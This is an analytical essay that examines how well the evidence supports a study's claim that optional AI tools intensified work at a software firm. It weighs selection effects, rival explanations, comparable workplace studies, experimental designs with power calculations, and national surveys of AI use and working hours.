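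Becker proposed publishing a "natural history" of the conclusions, which presents the evidence in the order the observer received it. For this study, that would mean reporting when Ye began to think about work effort. Becker argues that notes taken before an idea occurs to the observer may be the least biased, because the observer had no idea to defend, while later notes allow a deliberate search for exceptions. A note from May about an engineer prompting AI over a sandwich, written before Ye had any interest in breaks, would be better evidence of blurred boundaries than the same note from November. By November, though, she would also have known to look for exceptions, such as people who closed their laptops at lunch.

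## What does it mean for the evidence that AI use was optional?

Ranganathan and Ye put some weight on the fact that the firm offered enterprise subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not mandate their use. In the text that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprints, they write that workers did more "on their own initiative", because AI made doing more feel possible and often rewarding in itself. Later they call the extra effort "voluntary". Their reasoning seems to be:

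1. Nobody ordered the staff to use AI.
2. Staff who used it took on more work.
3. So they largely started the extra work themselves.

This conclusion needs another premise, because requiring people to use AI is different from requiring them to do more work. A manager who never mentions AI can still bring a deadline forward by two weeks, and the team may then use AI to meet it. To rule that out, the researchers need evidence that nobody asked for the additional work. They say that people took it on "often without being asked to do so", but that claim must rest on what Ye saw and heard, because the firm's policy on AI tools could not show whether anyone had asked for the work.

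The word "voluntary" also fits some of the staff better than others. When a designer chooses to build a prototype in code, an engineer then has to review it, even if he never uses AI himself. Ranganathan and Ye describe this burden on engineers, but when they call the extra effort voluntary, they don't separate it from the work that people chose.

### Pressure without an order

An employer that pays for AI subscriptions probably hopes people will use them. Ranganathan and Ye open their article by saying many companies worry about how to get more employees to use AI. They don't say whether managers at this firm checked who logged in, praised keen users in meetings or brought up AI in performance reviews. If managers did any of these things, employees could reasonably conclude that ignoring the tools would count against them.

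Colleagues can create pressure too. The researchers say that visible speed raised expectations at the firm, and Ye told Counts that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". Suppose one designer freely chooses to use AI and is the first to build a working prototype over lunch. Six months later, a designer who still takes a week over a sketch may look slow, even though nobody has told her to use AI. The researchers include this pressure in their own explanation, but it means that "on their own initiative" describes the start of the cycle better than its later rounds.

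Ranganathan and Ye do not discuss fear of losing one's job, but staff who took on tasks that might once have justified a new hire may have worried about their own jobs. They may also have had financial reasons to work hard. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* points out that people at start-ups may accept punishing hours in exchange for shares in the company. The same article quotes an anonymous worker at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, who said that staff there had been encouraged to handle a larger workload per person by "simply working harder", encouragement that a firm could give without mandating AI.

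Researchers could separate these pressures by asking people what they thought would happen if they stopped using AI for a month. Some might expect to be bored, and others to be the first laid off.

The researchers could fairly reply that they claimed only that people did more "often without being asked", which allows for some tight deadlines and some anxious employees. But that defence does not cover the stronger sentence about initiative, which also gives a motive. If some people took on more because they were worried or owned shares, the appeal of the tools is only part of the reason. Many people would also rather tell an interviewer they were keen than admit they were afraid.

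### What the lack of a mandate makes clearer

The firm did not require employees to use AI, so a formal mandate cannot explain the overwork Ye saw. If the firm had required daily use and sent each team's usage figures to the chief executive, staff might have taken on extra tasks just to use the tools, and it would have been hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the order. This matters to employers, who might otherwise blame the overwork on a strict policy and assume that a relaxed one would prevent it.

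Optional use also suits an observer who wants to see how norms form. Without a mandate from managers, an expectation to use AI has to develop from what people do and say to one another, some of it in meetings that Ye attended. For example, in May she might have noted surprise when a product manager demonstrated a working feature instead of a written proposal, and in October she might have noted someone asking why a proposal came without a working demo. Together, those notes would be good evidence that a norm was developing. The researchers have not published any such pair of notes, and some of the norms may have formed before Ye arrived.

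### How selection can look like an effect of AI

When people can choose whether to use a tool, those who choose it may already differ from those who don't, which can distort comparisons between the two groups. This is called selection. In an invented example, half of a firm's staff will take up AI. These future users already work 45 hours a week and the others 40, perhaps because ambitious people both stay late and like to try new tools.

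| | Before AI | After, if AI has no effect | After, if AI adds two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 45 hours | 45 hours | 47 hours |
| Non-users | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Gap | 5 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |

A researcher who arrives after the change and compares the two groups finds a gap of five hours even if AI has had no effect. If AI adds two hours, she finds a gap of seven and overstates the effect by five. If she had figures from before AI, she could subtract the original gap and get the right answer in both cases, provided the two groups' hours would have changed by the same amount without AI.

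Selection can also hide an effect. If the busiest people have no time to learn a new tool, the future users might start at 40 hours a week and the non-users at 45. AI could then add two hours to the users' week, and they would still work three hours less than the non-users. ActivTrak found that AI users have longer workdays than non-users, but that comparison alone can't show how much of the difference existed before anyone used AI.

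Ye asked people what had changed after AI arrived, so each interviewee was compared with their own past. Ranganathan and Ye do not report a comparison between users and non-users. An engineer who had always worked 45 hours a week would not count as a case of intensification just because she used AI. As long as people remember their earlier workload accurately, this removes the simplest kind of selection effect, in which people who already worked more were also more likely to use AI.

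Because AI use was optional, people also chose when to start and whether to continue. Someone who first tries an AI agent in the week that a large project begins will remember the agent and the long evenings as arriving together. Those who found AI exciting probably kept using it and had more to tell Ye than colleagues who gave up after two weeks. The published findings may therefore describe enthusiasts better than they describe the staff as a whole.

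How much selection affects the evidence depends on how many people used AI, which the researchers have not disclosed, though they refer to "enthusiastic AI adoption". If nearly everyone at the firm used it, the users cannot have been very different from the staff as a whole, but there would be almost nobody left to show what the year would have been like without AI. Giving people access at random would address selection directly, but it would also remove the free choice that makes this setting interesting.

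### Burawoy's machine shop

Sociologists observed people raising their own workloads long before generative AI. The best-known case is in Michael Burawoy's book *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). In 1974 Burawoy, then a doctoral student, took a job as a machine operator in a South Chicago factory. In Social Science Bites' *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (2016), he recalls telling managers and fellow workers that he was there to study them. The workers took no interest in his research but worried that his incompetence at the machines would get someone hurt.

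Burawoy was puzzled by how hard the operators worked. The factory paid piece rates, so they earned more if they produced more, but it guaranteed a minimum wage however little they did. He thought they worked hard because they had turned production into a game, which they called "making out". Minotakis (2026), in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, sets out the rules. Operators tried to produce more than 100% of the official rate, the point at which incentive pay began. Each set a personal target according to the job, the machine and their own experience. Some were content with 125%, while others were in a foul mood if they missed 140%, the recognised ceiling. Foremen helped them to make out, and fellow workers disciplined anyone who went over the ceiling. Burawoy argued that playing the game did more than the money to align the workers' interests with those of management.

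Burawoy's operators resembled the staff at the Berkeley firm mainly in how the effort felt. Both groups pushed themselves, got some satisfaction from it, and could fail to notice how much they were doing. When Burawoy asked operators why they worked so hard, they were furious, because they did not believe they did. The software staff who sent prompts over lunch rarely felt that they were doing extra work either. If a questionnaire had asked either group whether they were overexerting themselves, they could easily have said no.

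The comparison fails on pay and limits. Operators who made out earned more, whereas Ranganathan and Ye mention no bonus for writing code outside one's job. The operators also had a ceiling, which they enforced on one another. The published account of the software firm describes no such ceiling, and the cycle Ranganathan and Ye describe depends on expectations that keep rising. Burawoy's game can help explain why people join in willingly, but not why the workload would keep growing.

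Burawoy ran a machine for wages and could experience the appeal of the game himself, whereas Ye watched people work and talked to them but has not said that she did any of the firm's work. Burawoy was also more intrusive, deliberately provoking small crises to see what held the workplace together, including by asking the question that angered the operators. Ye's published questions are gentler, which probably disturbed the office less but may also have left some assumptions unchallenged.

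Burawoy later told Varela (2019), in an interview that shares the title of his book *Manufacturing Consent*, that the book had described a protected part of the economy with strong unions. He said that workers tend to be quieter where jobs are precarious, and that it is an open question whether this is consent or a form of compliance. Without knowing how secure the software staff felt in their jobs, a reader can't tell whether they were consenting or complying.

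He also had some evidence on insecurity from a Hungarian machine shop where he worked in the 1980s. It had similar machinery and also paid piece rates, but had no guaranteed minimum. By his account, people there worked even harder because their wages were less secure. The two factories were in different political systems and differed in many other ways, so this is suggestive at most. Still, Ranganathan and Ye have no second firm for even a rough comparison.

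### Professionals and their BlackBerrys

A closer match is *The Autonomy Paradox* (2013), in which Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates studied professionals who used handheld email devices to work wherever and whenever they liked. In the short term, the devices gave each person flexibility, peace of mind and control. But as more people answered messages at all hours, everyone came to expect it, and the professionals became less able to disconnect. They had described their use of the devices as a sign of personal autonomy, but their collective use reduced the autonomy they had in practice.

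*CrackBerries*, an interim report by Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, probably describes part of the fieldwork behind the 2013 paper, since the same government grant funded both. By then the researchers had conducted 69 semi-structured interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. They had interviewed all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm and held 22 interviews at a law firm with 270 lawyers, 12 with other investment professionals and eight with spouses. They had also begun follow-up interviews in which they went through one or two days of a participant's messages with that person.

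Interviews with spouses would have helped the Berkeley study, which has little evidence about evening work. In her lecture *CrackBerrys*, Yates (2014) reported that some spouses had woken at three in the morning to find their partners checking email. An engineer's spouse could have given a similar account of late-night prompting.

In both studies, people chose to use a tool that felt good in the moment, expectations rose without an order from above, and it became harder to stop working. The BlackBerry users also thought the growing pressure had nothing to do with their own use of the device, though each late reply helped create it. If Ye's interviewees made the same mistake, they could have sincerely told her that the pace at the firm had risen while they themselves were only experimenting.

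The email research also shows how hard it is to decide whether such behaviour is voluntary. In 2007 Mazmanian told MIT News (*MIT Sloan study asks*) that many people felt trapped by the expectation that they would always be available. She described a group of partners who agreed on rules for using their BlackBerrys but could not keep to them in their own meetings. Kolb's 2013 blog post *The Autonomy Paradox*, named after the paper, quotes a passage in which Mazmanian and her co-authors say that professionals reported feeling competent and in control "rather than feeling frustrated or trapped". The two descriptions may concern different people, since Mazmanian worked with several companies, or the same people may have felt both, as some of Ye's interviewees did.

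Someone who receives an email at 11 p.m. may feel obliged to answer it, but colleagues need never know about an AI prompt sent at that hour. For AI use to raise expectations, other people have to see the results, such as a prototype that is ready by morning. The nearest equivalent to the late email is the unfinished code that a designer submits for an engineer to repair. The email study also has no real counterpart to task expansion, since a lawyer with a BlackBerry is still doing legal work.

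Mazmanian's doctoral research, *Understanding the BlackBerry* (2009), gives a further reason for caution. She followed in-house lawyers and travelling sales staff at one footwear and apparel company over time. The lawyers turned constant access to email into a constraint on one another, while the sales staff, using the same kind of device, gained autonomy and personal time. Mazmanian attributed the difference partly to what each group thought clients, colleagues and superiors expected, and partly to how well constant availability fitted their idea of their profession. The Berkeley firm's engineers, designers and operations staff could have differed just as much in how they used optional AI, and Ranganathan and Ye have not yet published findings for each group.

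## Can this design show that AI caused the extra work, and what would?

When Ranganathan and Ye write that AI tools "consistently intensified" work, they mean that the staff did more in 2025 than they would have without AI. Researchers can't observe that alternative, so they usually estimate it from a baseline measured before the change and a comparison group of similar people without the tool, but Ranganathan and Ye report neither.

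Suppose an engineer spends six hours a week reviewing code in November 2025 and remembers spending two before AI arrived. The increase seems to be four hours. A baseline measurement might show that he had spent three, so the increase was three hours. Engineers at a similar firm without AI might have gone from three hours to five over the same period, because software firms everywhere were busier. In that case, AI added one hour to his week.

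The evidence about work at the firm before AI comes mostly from what people remembered when Ye interviewed them, since neither she nor Ranganathan mentions any measurements from that period.

### Rival explanations

The company's growth could have caused the extra work. If the firm signed several large customers in the summer of 2025, engineers would have had more code to review, whoever wrote it. Designers might have started coding because the engineers no longer had time for small requests. The new customers would then have caused the extra work, and staff would have used AI to cope with it. Ye attended meetings, so she probably knew of any surge in customers or big deadline, but she and Ranganathan neither mention one nor rule one out. They could check by comparing job functions, since new customers would add work for operations staff who rarely use AI as well as for designers who use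 it daily.

A tense job market could have had a similar effect. Ranganathan and Ye treat the work that staff absorbed in place of new hires as a result of AI, because people could do more and the firm had less need to hire. But the firm may have frozen hiring first, leaving the remaining staff to turn to AI to get through the work. This is plausible given the reduced hiring that Anthropic's interviewees described, although they worked at other companies and the interviews came out 11 months after Ye's fieldwork ended. In both cases, an observer would see a product manager writing code that no engineer was free to write. Dates would help to show which came first. If the firm cancelled a vacancy in March and the product manager submitted her first code in May, the hiring freeze would look like the more likely cause.

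Novelty could also explain the extra work. Someone who has just been given a coding agent may build three prototypes in a fortnight and none the month after. This would inflate task expansion in particular, since workers described much of it as "just trying things". Some of the engineers' burden may also have been temporary, because colleagues who needed coaching in 2025 may need less later. Ranganathan and Ye expect the workload to stay after the excitement fades, but they do not report following anyone long enough to see this.

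The tools changed during the fieldwork. In May 2025, OpenAI launched its Codex coding agent and Anthropic made its agent Claude Code generally available. An employee who ran several agents side by side in November may have had no practical way to do so in April. This makes the self-reinforcing cycle especially hard to establish. If people attempted more in the autumn than in the spring, the reason could be rising expectations, as the researchers argue, or better software. But if habits at the firm changed within weeks of a new tool's release, that would be evidence that AI was the cause, because customer demand and hiring freezes don't depend on when AI companies release tools.

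Faulty recall could affect what engineers said about repairing other people's code. *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research* (Chatman and Flynn, 2005) describes Flynn's studies of favours between colleagues, in which employees recalled giving more help than they had received. He then ran an experiment in which some people gave a favour and others received it, and he varied how long they waited before rating it. At first the receivers valued the favour more than the givers did, but over time the receivers' ratings fell and the givers' rose. He found the same pattern among airline employees who had covered one another's shifts.

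An engineer who did a designer a favour by fixing her code in May may remember it in November as a bigger sacrifice than it was, while she may have half forgotten it. The parallel with Flynn's study is loose, because its participants rated how much a favour was worth, not how many hours it took. Still, it is a reason to trust an interview from the week of the repair more than one from six months later.

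Reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them, is a weaker explanation. Staff who knew that Ye was interested in AI may have used it more when she sat nearby. But people with jobs to do can hardly keep up a performance for eight months, and an engineer who answers a colleague late at night is unlikely to be doing it for a researcher. Reactivity may have affected the interviews more, since asking people about their workload may lead them to notice and resent work they had taken for granted.

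Growth and reduced hiring are the most serious rival explanations, because either could have produced longer days and new duties without AI. Several of these explanations could also be partly true alongside the researchers' own. Some could even have hidden part of AI's effect. For example, if business was slow that year, AI may have added more work than Ye could see.

### What an observer can trace

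Ye could sometimes trace extra work to AI without a comparison group by observing how it arose. For example, she could watch a product manager prompt an AI tool, see the result become a new task, and see an engineer stop his own work to review it.

In the earlier example, a product manager builds an invoice feature with AI and leaves an engineer to finish it at 9:15 p.m. A deadline could explain why the engineer was working late that week, but not why he was repairing code by someone who doesn't normally write any. That is very hard to explain without AI.

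Ye could also ask people why they took on the extra work. If the product manager says engineering had told her to wait until August, the shortage of engineers becomes a more likely cause. If she says she wanted to try the tool and this job was small enough, the tool's appeal becomes a more likely cause.

This kind of tracing is good evidence about what caused particular events, but much weaker evidence about the firm's total work, because added work is easier to observe than saved work. Ye could watch an engineer repair a designer's code, but she could not watch a routine test he never had to write or a meeting nobody needed to hold. Even an unbiased observer would probably collect more examples of added work than of saved work.

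### How much support each claim has

Ranganathan and Ye rarely say which source supports a statement in the magazine, so the last column of this table lists the evidence that could support each claim.

| Claim | Support so far | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Task expansion: designers and product managers write code, and engineers repair it | Practice that Ye could see | Office observation and message threads |
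| Blurred boundaries: people prompt AI at lunch and in meetings | Practice that Ye could see | Office observation |
| Blurred boundaries: people work in the evening and early morning | Practice that people reported | Interviews, and messages for the part that involved colleagues |
| Multitasking: people keep several AI-assisted tasks going | Practice that Ye could see | Office observation, with interviews for the strain |
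| People feel busier, under more pressure and less rested | Experience that people reported | Interviews, ideally with the same person at different dates |
| AI use, expectations and workload drive one another upwards | The researchers' inference | Dated notes, messages and interviews from the same teams |
| Burnout, errors and staff turnover follow | No published measurements | Questionnaires, bug records and personnel records |
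| An "AI practice" would help | Proposal that nobody has tested | A trial |

The claims near the top are narrower and easier to believe. Employers will probably care most about those near the bottom, but some of these are hard to measure in a firm of 200 people. For example, if 30 people leave in a normal year and 36 leave after AI arrives, the increase is well within ordinary variation. Errors are easier to count, but a firm that produces more code will have more bugs even if the code is no worse, so researchers would need to measure bugs per change.

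### The "AI practice"

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies adopt an "AI practice", meaning norms for how people use AI, when they stop, and how far work should expand. They suggest three elements. Intentional pauses interrupt fast work, for instance by requiring a team to produce one counterargument and one explicit link to the organisation's goals before a major decision. Sequencing means controlling when work moves forward, by batching non-urgent notifications and protecting periods of concentration. Human grounding means setting aside time for conversation, partly because people who work alone with AI hear fewer points of view.

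These suggestions are sensible, but some of the reasoning depends on predictions that could be wrong. In the American Association for Physician Leadership copy of the article, Ranganathan and Ye write that the pauses "would not slow work overall" and that asking employees to regulate themselves "isn't a winning strategy". They describe no team that tried either approach.

The proposal also addresses some findings better than others. Batching notifications could reduce the switching that comes with multitasking, and protected breaks might restore some rest, but neither would reduce the number of half-finished changes that designers send to engineers. Requiring designers to find an engineer willing to review their code before they start writing it would address that problem more directly. The definition of an AI practice includes norms about how far work should expand, but none of the three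 elements is such a norm.

### From fieldwork to a test

Full-cycle research is a programme that moves from field observation to measurement or experiment and back. The psychologist Robert Cialdini introduced the idea in social psychology. Chatman and Flynn, the first of whom was at Haas, adapted it for research on organisations. In their version, researchers:

1. observe something interesting in the field;
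2. develop a theory about its causes;
3. test the theory by experiment;
4. return to the field, where further observation may refine the theory or suggest a new one.

Chatman and Flynn argue that observation is better at showing that something exists ("natural proof") and that experiments are better at showing why it happens ("causal proof"). By that standard, Ranganathan and Ye have published the first two stages of research, but their headline is a causal claim, which needs the third stage, an experiment.

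One of Chatman and Flynn's examples is Barry Staw's research on why people put more money into failing projects. Staw first noticed the tendency in the Vietnam War and in his father's struggling chain of discount shops. He reproduced it in an experiment with a hypothetical investment, then went back to the field with a colleague to study real cases, including a nuclear power station that cost more than $5 billion and never operated. Those cases led him to run further experiments on what might stop people from putting in more money. A trial of the AI practice would be a similar step.

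Ranganathan has used the approach herself and discussed it in Talking About Organizations' *Episode 3* (2019). The podcast's makers describe the approach as promising but challenging and still relatively rare. For *The Artisan and His Audience* (2018), she spent eight months among people who make and sell wooden toys and jewellery in Channapatna, in southern India. She found that the makers identified strongly with their work, while traders who sold the same products did not, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The traders gave her a comparison group. She added a field experiment and two rounds of surveys, and concluded, in VoxDev's summary, that makers attached to their products gave discounts to discerning buyers, even those willing to pay a lot.

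### A precedent in a garment factory

Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, studied another technology that changed how hard people worked without being tied to rewards or punishments. In late 2012, an Indian factory that makes men's suits installed scanners on some of its production lines. Workers scanned an electronic tag on each garment before working on it. A screen then showed them how many pieces they had done and their efficiency as a percentage of a target. The factory did not link the figures to pay, and supervisors rarely checked them, partly because they could do so only from a computer on another floor.

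Ranganathan and a research assistant spent about three days a week at the factory from June 2014 to June 2015 and conducted 40 semi-structured interviews. They found that workers had turned the figures into a private game, which one described as "slipping into a game without even realizing it". On the trouser lines, where the work was simple and quantity mattered most, people enjoyed trying to beat the previous day's score. Jacket workers took more pride in quality, since the smallest error could leave a wrinkle, and some felt the scanners reduced them to a number. Ranganathan and Benson therefore predicted that the scanners would raise productivity in simple work and lower it in complex work.

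They tested this with the factory's daily records from 2009 to 2014. Two of the nine trouser lines and one of the three jacket lines had received scanners. Managers had picked these lines because they were closest to the offices of the engineers who maintained the equipment. That reason was unrelated to productivity, so the other lines made a reasonable comparison group.

| Lines | Efficiency before | Efficiency after | Change in percentage points |
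|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers, with scanners | 64.2% | 73.0% | +8.8 |
| Trousers, without scanners | 59.4% | 60.1% | +0.7 |
| Jackets, with scanners | 68.8% | 63.9% | −4.9 |
| Jackets, without scanners | 57.5% | 62.1% | +4.5 |

(The researchers calculated the changes before rounding.)

The researchers estimated the effect by subtracting the change on the lines without scanners from the change on the lines with them, a method called difference-in-differences. They found a gain of 8.1 points for trousers and a loss of 9.4 points for jackets. The method assumes that both sets of lines would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the researchers' tests supported this. Without the comparison lines, they would have put the jacket loss at 4.9 points, because they would not have known that the other jacket lines were improving.

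The jacket estimate is less secure than the trouser estimate because it depends on one line with scanners and two without. To check whether complexity explained the difference, Ranganathan and Benson compared tasks within the trouser lines. Efficiency rose by about five points on simple tasks and fell by about four on complex ones, although the gain on simple tasks was not quite statistically significant. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time* describes the hypothesis as confirmed, which is fair for the overall pattern but slightly overstates the evidence for each part.

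Ranganathan and Benson needed the fieldwork to make sense of the statistics. Across all 12 lines, the average effect was 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and an economist with only the output data might have concluded that the scanners did nothing. Ranganathan and Benson knew from the factory floor to separate simple work from complex work. They also used the statistics to correct what people had told them. The head of production said that "simply installing the RFID machines seemed to improve production" (RFID is the technology in the tags), which was true for trousers but not for jackets.

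The same thing could have happened at the software firm, with AI adding to the engineers' work and reducing that of the operations staff. "Consistently intensified" would then be wrong for the operations staff, and an average for the whole firm could hide both effects.

Ranganathan and Benson acknowledge that they could not test statistically whether the private game was the reason for the changes, so they relied on what workers said and did. Chatman and Flynn's division of labour is slightly too simple, because the factory's output data showed that the scanners had an effect, but the best evidence for why came from watching workers and asking them.

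The factory study also addressed several rival explanations that remain open in the AI study. Ranganathan arrived about a year and a half after the scanners, when the novelty had probably worn off. The results held when she and Benson left out the data from after her arrival, so her presence cannot explain them. She had approached the chief executive about women's employment in the garment industry without mentioning the scanners, which gave people less reason to put on a show of using them. The researchers also tested whether differences in workers' skills or motivation could explain the pattern and found this unlikely.

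The earlier figures came from records the factory had kept by hand for its own purposes, so a baseline could be recovered years later. The software firm probably has similar records in its code repository, which normally stores the author and date of every change. If the records go back far enough, Ranganathan and Ye could count how many changes designers submitted each month before and after the firm bought AI subscriptions. They would still have to rely on people's memories of how tired they used to be.

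### A follow-up experiment

The factory happened to install scanners on some lines and not others. Researchers can create a similar comparison themselves. For example, a company buying a new AI coding agent could give it to half its staff, chosen by lottery, and to the other half six months later. The two groups would then differ at the start only by chance. Deadlines, new customers and the job market affect both groups, so if people with the agent work much longer days than those still waiting, the agent is the likely reason.

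The difference has to be large enough to stand out from chance. With 100 people in each group, the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect is:

2.8 × 1.5 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.59 hours, or about 36 minutes a day

- **1.5** is the standard deviation in hours, a measure of how much the working day varies from person to person. If the average day is eight hours and the lengths follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people work between 6.5 and 9.5 hours. The figure is an assumption, and the company would have to check it.
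- **√(2/100)** reflects the number of people. Chance differences between two averages shrink as the groups grow. Multiplied by 1.5, it gives about 0.21 hours, or 13 minutes, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Statisticians call this the standard error.
- **2.8** is the number of standard errors that the true effect has to reach, and it is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The extra 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which means that it would find a real effect of this size four times out of five.

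But a lottery among individuals could make the agent's effect look smaller than it is. If a designer has the agent and the engineer beside her does not, he may still spend his evening repairing her code, and his longer day would count towards the group without AI. Drawing lots for whole teams that include both designers and engineers would be better, because most of the repairs would then stay within one group.

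Drawing lots for teams makes the experiment less precise because teammates resemble one another, since they share a manager and deadlines. Eight people from one team therefore provide less information than eight from different teams. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of variation in working days that comes from differences between teams. If it is 0.05 and each team has eight people, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35. The smallest detectable effect grows by the square root of that factor, about 1.16, from 36 minutes to about 41.

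Forty-one minutes a day is almost three and a half hours a week, and a much smaller increase could still matter to employees. If the true effect were 20 minutes a day, this experiment would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and a company that found no significant difference could wrongly conclude that the agent had added no work. The experiment would need about 430 people in each group to have 80% power to detect that effect. Splitting the staff of the firm in the Berkeley study would give only about 100 per group. Larger trials are possible, and Microsoft has run one with its own AI assistant.

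Measuring everyone's working day before the lottery is an easier way to gain precision. Much of the variation comes from some people consistently working longer days than others, and researchers can adjust for that if they have a baseline. If the average length of people's working days before the experiment had a correlation of 0.7 with the average during it, the adjustment could reduce the smallest detectable effect from 41 minutes to roughly 30.

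By late 2026, few software companies would agree to keep half their staff away from AI for six months. They might be more willing to test the "AI practice" the researchers recommend, with every team keeping its AI tools and half the teams adopting the pauses and protected time. That trial could show whether the advice reduces the extra work now, but not whether AI caused it in 2025.

Either experiment would also need an observer, because the length of the working day would not show whether people were doing more in the same hours.

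## What do surveys show that the fieldwork cannot, and what do they miss?

Ranganathan and Ye cannot say how common intensification is, because they studied one firm and have published no counts even for that firm. Survey researchers can estimate how common it is across a whole country, partly by giving more weight to answers from groups underrepresented among respondents. But respondents can report only what the questionnaire asks about, and they do not always know the answer.

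Bick and colleagues use the Real-Time Population Survey, a repeated national online survey of the American labour market. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker ten tasks that a federal database lists as most important for their occupation. Workers ticked the tasks they regularly did, then those for which they had used generative AI. Many occupations had users, but users were seldom a majority, a pattern the researchers call "widespread but shallow". Use was most common in management and professional jobs, especially in business, finance and computing.

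The list of ten tasks also shows how a good survey can miss what Ye saw. A product designer who has begun writing code would probably see ten design tasks. She could report using AI for her sketches but would have nowhere to record the coding. Task expansion could therefore be common among the survey's respondents without appearing in the results. This isn't a flaw in the study, because Bick and colleagues wanted to measure adoption, not workload.

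### Less working time in Korea

The survey that seems to contradict the Berkeley study most directly took place during Ye's fieldwork. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 South Korean workers for the Bank of Korea between 19 May and 17 June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Among these recent users, AI had cut working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change, some reported savings of more than 20%, and a small group said AI had increased their working time.

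Respondents gave their actual weekly hours, excluding breaks and idle time, and picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation. For each task, they said how AI had changed the time it took, for example by cutting 30 minutes a day on five days a week. They also rated their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly took the saved time as leisure at work, which is nearly the opposite of intensification.

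Both results can still be true. Average working time can fall even if a minority work more. If one user in 20 worked 10% longer and the rest worked 4.5% less, the average would fall by about 3.8%. Staff at technology firms are also a small part of any national sample. One of Suh and Oh's breakdowns by occupation includes only 65 IT professionals and technicians.

The two groups of workers may also have differed in how much control they had over their workload. Suh and Oh suggest that many employers set fixed output targets, so an office clerk who finishes the day's forms early can rest. A product manager can always start on another feature, and Ranganathan and Ye report that people at the technology firm often took on work without being asked.

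The Korean questions would also have missed some of the extra work at that firm. New tasks from outside a person's occupation might not be on the list. Suh and Oh calculate the whole workforce's 1.4% saving by multiplying the users' 3.8% saving by their share of workers, which treats non-users' hours as unchanged. This would leave out the extra hours of an engineer who does not use AI but spends his evenings repairing colleagues' AI-written code.

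The exact size of the saving is also uncertain. Suh and Oh say that savings were largest in professional and administrative occupations, at about 2.8% and 1.9% of users' time. But both figures are below the overall average of 3.8%, which is impossible if these groups saved the most. Even so, their survey is a good reason not to assume that AI usually intensifies work, because it covers thousands of people in all kinds of jobs and few of them reported longer hours.

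### Longer days in American time diaries

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of Suh and Oh. It used diaries from about 124,000 people who took part in the American Time Use Survey between 2004 and 2023, each accounting for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. Respondents do not have to judge how AI affected their day, so their opinions of AI are unlikely to affect the hours they report. The researchers combined the diaries with a score for each occupation's exposure to AI, which they produced by having one of OpenAI's GPT models compare the occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents.

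Over the whole period, people in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than people in occupations at the 25th, after adjustment for differences such as industry and state. The association was about half as large when the researchers compared each occupation with itself over time. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the same difference in exposure was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours a week. Jiang and colleagues kept the main finding in a later draft from December 2025.

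Ranganathan and Ye's explanation emphasises workers' own initiative. Jiang and colleagues instead argue that AI makes an hour of work more productive and helps employers monitor effort, while workers with little bargaining power cannot turn the gains into free time. The extra hours were greatest where a few employers dominated local hiring or where firms faced strong competition for customers. After the move to remote work in 2020, hours also rose more in jobs more exposed to AI monitoring, but not among the self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them.

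The main weakness is that the data show how exposed each occupation was, but not which of the people who filled in the diaries had ever opened ChatGPT. The increase of 3.75 hours a week is also large, at more than a tenth of the average respondent's 35.2-hour week, and the diaries cover barely a year after ChatGPT's release. If the share of workers using ChatGPT was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, and only users worked longer, each would have had to add 15 hours a week. Faster colleagues or closer monitoring could have lengthened non-users' days as well, but other changes in office work after the pandemic probably explain part of the increase.

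The study also offers little direct support for the Berkeley findings. Jiang and colleagues left the technology sector out of their main analysis because they wanted to study industries that use AI rather than invent it. Their data end before AI agents became common. The 15-minute intervals are also too coarse to capture some of what Ye saw, since someone who sends a prompt during lunch will probably record only "lunch".

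### Supervising AI and repairing colleagues' work

Surveys of programmers come closer to the Berkeley setting. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) sent professional engineers a questionnaire in October 2024 and another in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people taking part in both. They recruited mainly through their professional networks, and 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand, so the percentages do not represent engineers in general. But the study followed the same people over time, which neither the Korean survey nor the diaries did.

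The questionnaire asked people whether they felt they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when they had an AI assistant. By April 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing code was the only task with an average above the midpoint ("about the same"), at 3.15 on a five-point scale. Among people who answered both times, no single task changed by a statistically significant amount. But when Vella and Blincoe combined the tasks into two groups, they found a significant shift from creating software towards checking it.

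Sixty-nine percent of respondents reported spending less time on the six tasks overall. The written answers suggest that some of that time went to directing the AI, judging its suggestions and correcting its mistakes, none of which was on the list. Vella and Blincoe propose calling this "supervisory engineering work." They noticed it largely because they had left space for people to describe changes in their own words, which is the part of a questionnaire most like an interview.

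The engineers at the Berkeley firm had a related burden, but much of what they checked came from other people. An engineer can stop using his own AI assistant if it wastes his time, but he has less choice when a designer submits half-finished code and expects an answer. Vella and Blincoe's question begins "When using an AI coding assistant", so it does not clearly cover code from colleagues, and they excluded engineers who did not use AI. A few written answers do mention colleagues. One engineer trusted developers who relied heavily on AI "much less to know what exactly their code is doing".

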